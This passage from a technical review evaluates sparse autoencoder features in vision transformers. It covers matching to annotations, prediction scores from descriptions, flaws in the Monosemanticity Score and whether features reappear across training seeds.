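On scenes, matching improved with dictionary size for all four types of SAE and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. Larger dictionaries can therefore match annotations better while responding less well to the controlled change, most clearly for top-k SAEs on birds. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the best size depends on the type of SAE and the network. With DINOv2, the response to the controlled change generally declined less as dictionaries grew, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the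 bird edits at the largest sizes.

For example, one feature matched "sports ball", and its top four images all show tennis. One of them has no visible ball, so the feature may respond to tennis in general.

Features matched to attributes that an edit did not target still switched on or off in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. Unrelated features therefore react to edits fairly often, although Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Their study did not compare SAE features with the transformers' own units, so it shows that the features match concepts better than chance but not that they match them better than units do.

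### Predicting activations from a description

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compares SAE features with units using a test adapted from language-model research. In this test, a model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict the feature's activations.

1. Train an SAE on the activations at separate positions of each image.
2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
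3. Take the feature's ten most activating images. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask it what the feature responds to.
4. Give a language model this description and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each square, from 0 to 10.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

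If the description is "antlers", the model should predict high values for squares whose captions mention antlers. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average score dropped to about zero, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. The score also depends on the captioning model. If the captions describe antlers as "brown, textured shapes", even a perfect antler feature could score badly.

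Sixteen people did the same two tasks for a branch feature and a water feature, with images instead of captions, to test whether their predictions resembled the language model's. The model scored higher than the average participant for both branches (0.66 against 0.51) and water (0.88 against 0.63). Across 14 images, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, which suggests that both find some of the same images difficult, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.13 to 0.87). Two features are too few to show that the method would rank features as people do.

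The next table compares the final layer of DINOv2 with three SAEs trained on it, using bird photographs. The matching-pursuit SAE chooses its active features one at a time.

| | Share of features active | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw units | – | 0.276 |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 50% | 0.349 |
| Top-k SAE | 20% | 0.162 |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 0.8% | 0.348 |

In this comparison, two of the three SAEs described the layer better than the units did, while the top-k SAE did much worse. The SAE with a sparsity penalty had about 6,000 of its 12,288 features active at once, so its advantage is little evidence in favor of sparse codes. The matching-pursuit SAE is better evidence, since it scored about as well with only 100 active features.

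### Why the usual measures disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the prediction score with common measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and the similarity between different features' directions, across 27 combinations of SAE, network and dataset. Only three pairs of measures had correlations stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. The prediction score did not correlate strongly with any other measure, so a researcher can't assume that the SAE with the best reconstruction has features that are easy to describe.

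One of these measures is the Monosemanticity Score, introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). It is a weighted average of the similarity between images:

score = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

The sums run over all pairs of different images, a is the feature's activation scaled from 0 to 1, and s is the similarity that a separate network assigns to the pair. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 for each of two stags and 0.5 for a violin. If the stags have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.2 with the violin, the score is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

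In that study, sparser codes and larger dictionaries raised the score, and a large human study supported the score as a measure of what people see. But Klotz and colleagues found that it hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. The score also depends on the separate network used to compare images. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that the average similarity between two images is 0.52 with CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3, so using CLIP inflates the scores. They propose instead comparing images by which SAE features they activate, which doesn't require a second network.

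Chiaburu and colleagues found that raw units had a higher Monosemanticity Score than SAE features (0.060 against 0.050), although the raw units had a lower prediction score. The formula they give may explain this, because it divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight and so penalises any feature that is rarely active. A feature that fired only for 100 identical photographs of antlers in a set of 50,000 images would score about 0.000004 instead of 1. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, the Monosemanticity Score was highest for the SAE with the largest number of active features and lowest for the one with the fewest. The lack of correlation between this score and the prediction score is therefore weak evidence against the original measure.

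Class labels are a poor substitute for these measures because many concepts, such as antlers, have no ImageNet class. For each feature, Jacquier and colleagues calculated what share of the images that activate it belong to the most common ImageNet class among them. The average for their standard top-k SAEs was between 7% and 29%.

### Would a second SAE find the same features?

An SAE starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. Researchers measure this by pairing up the features of two SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared if the same pairing is best for both the encoder and the decoder, and both similarities exceed 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

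How many features reappear depends heavily on training settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. Six statistics from a single SAE predicted fairly well which features would reappear (AUC 0.87).

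Training on more data also makes SAEs more likely to find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model SAEs trained on small amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one model, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already nearly as accurate as the reference's, so an SAE can reproduce a layer accurately with features that another SAE would not find.

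The features that fail to reappear may matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have little effect individually, but groups of them occupy similar regions of the activation space in each run. For example, one SAE might divide antlers into moose antlers and reindeer antlers, while another might divide them into front and side views. Both would contain information about antlers, but neither division would come from the network itself.

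Two features with similar directions can still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating each feature of a matched pair changes the output in the same way. In DINOv2, the share of pairs whose ablations do so rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

Anyone who finds an "antler" feature should train a second SAE and check that a similar feature appears, fires for the same photographs and has the same effect when ablated. A unit doesn't need this check, because it is part of the network and stays the same however researchers analyse it.
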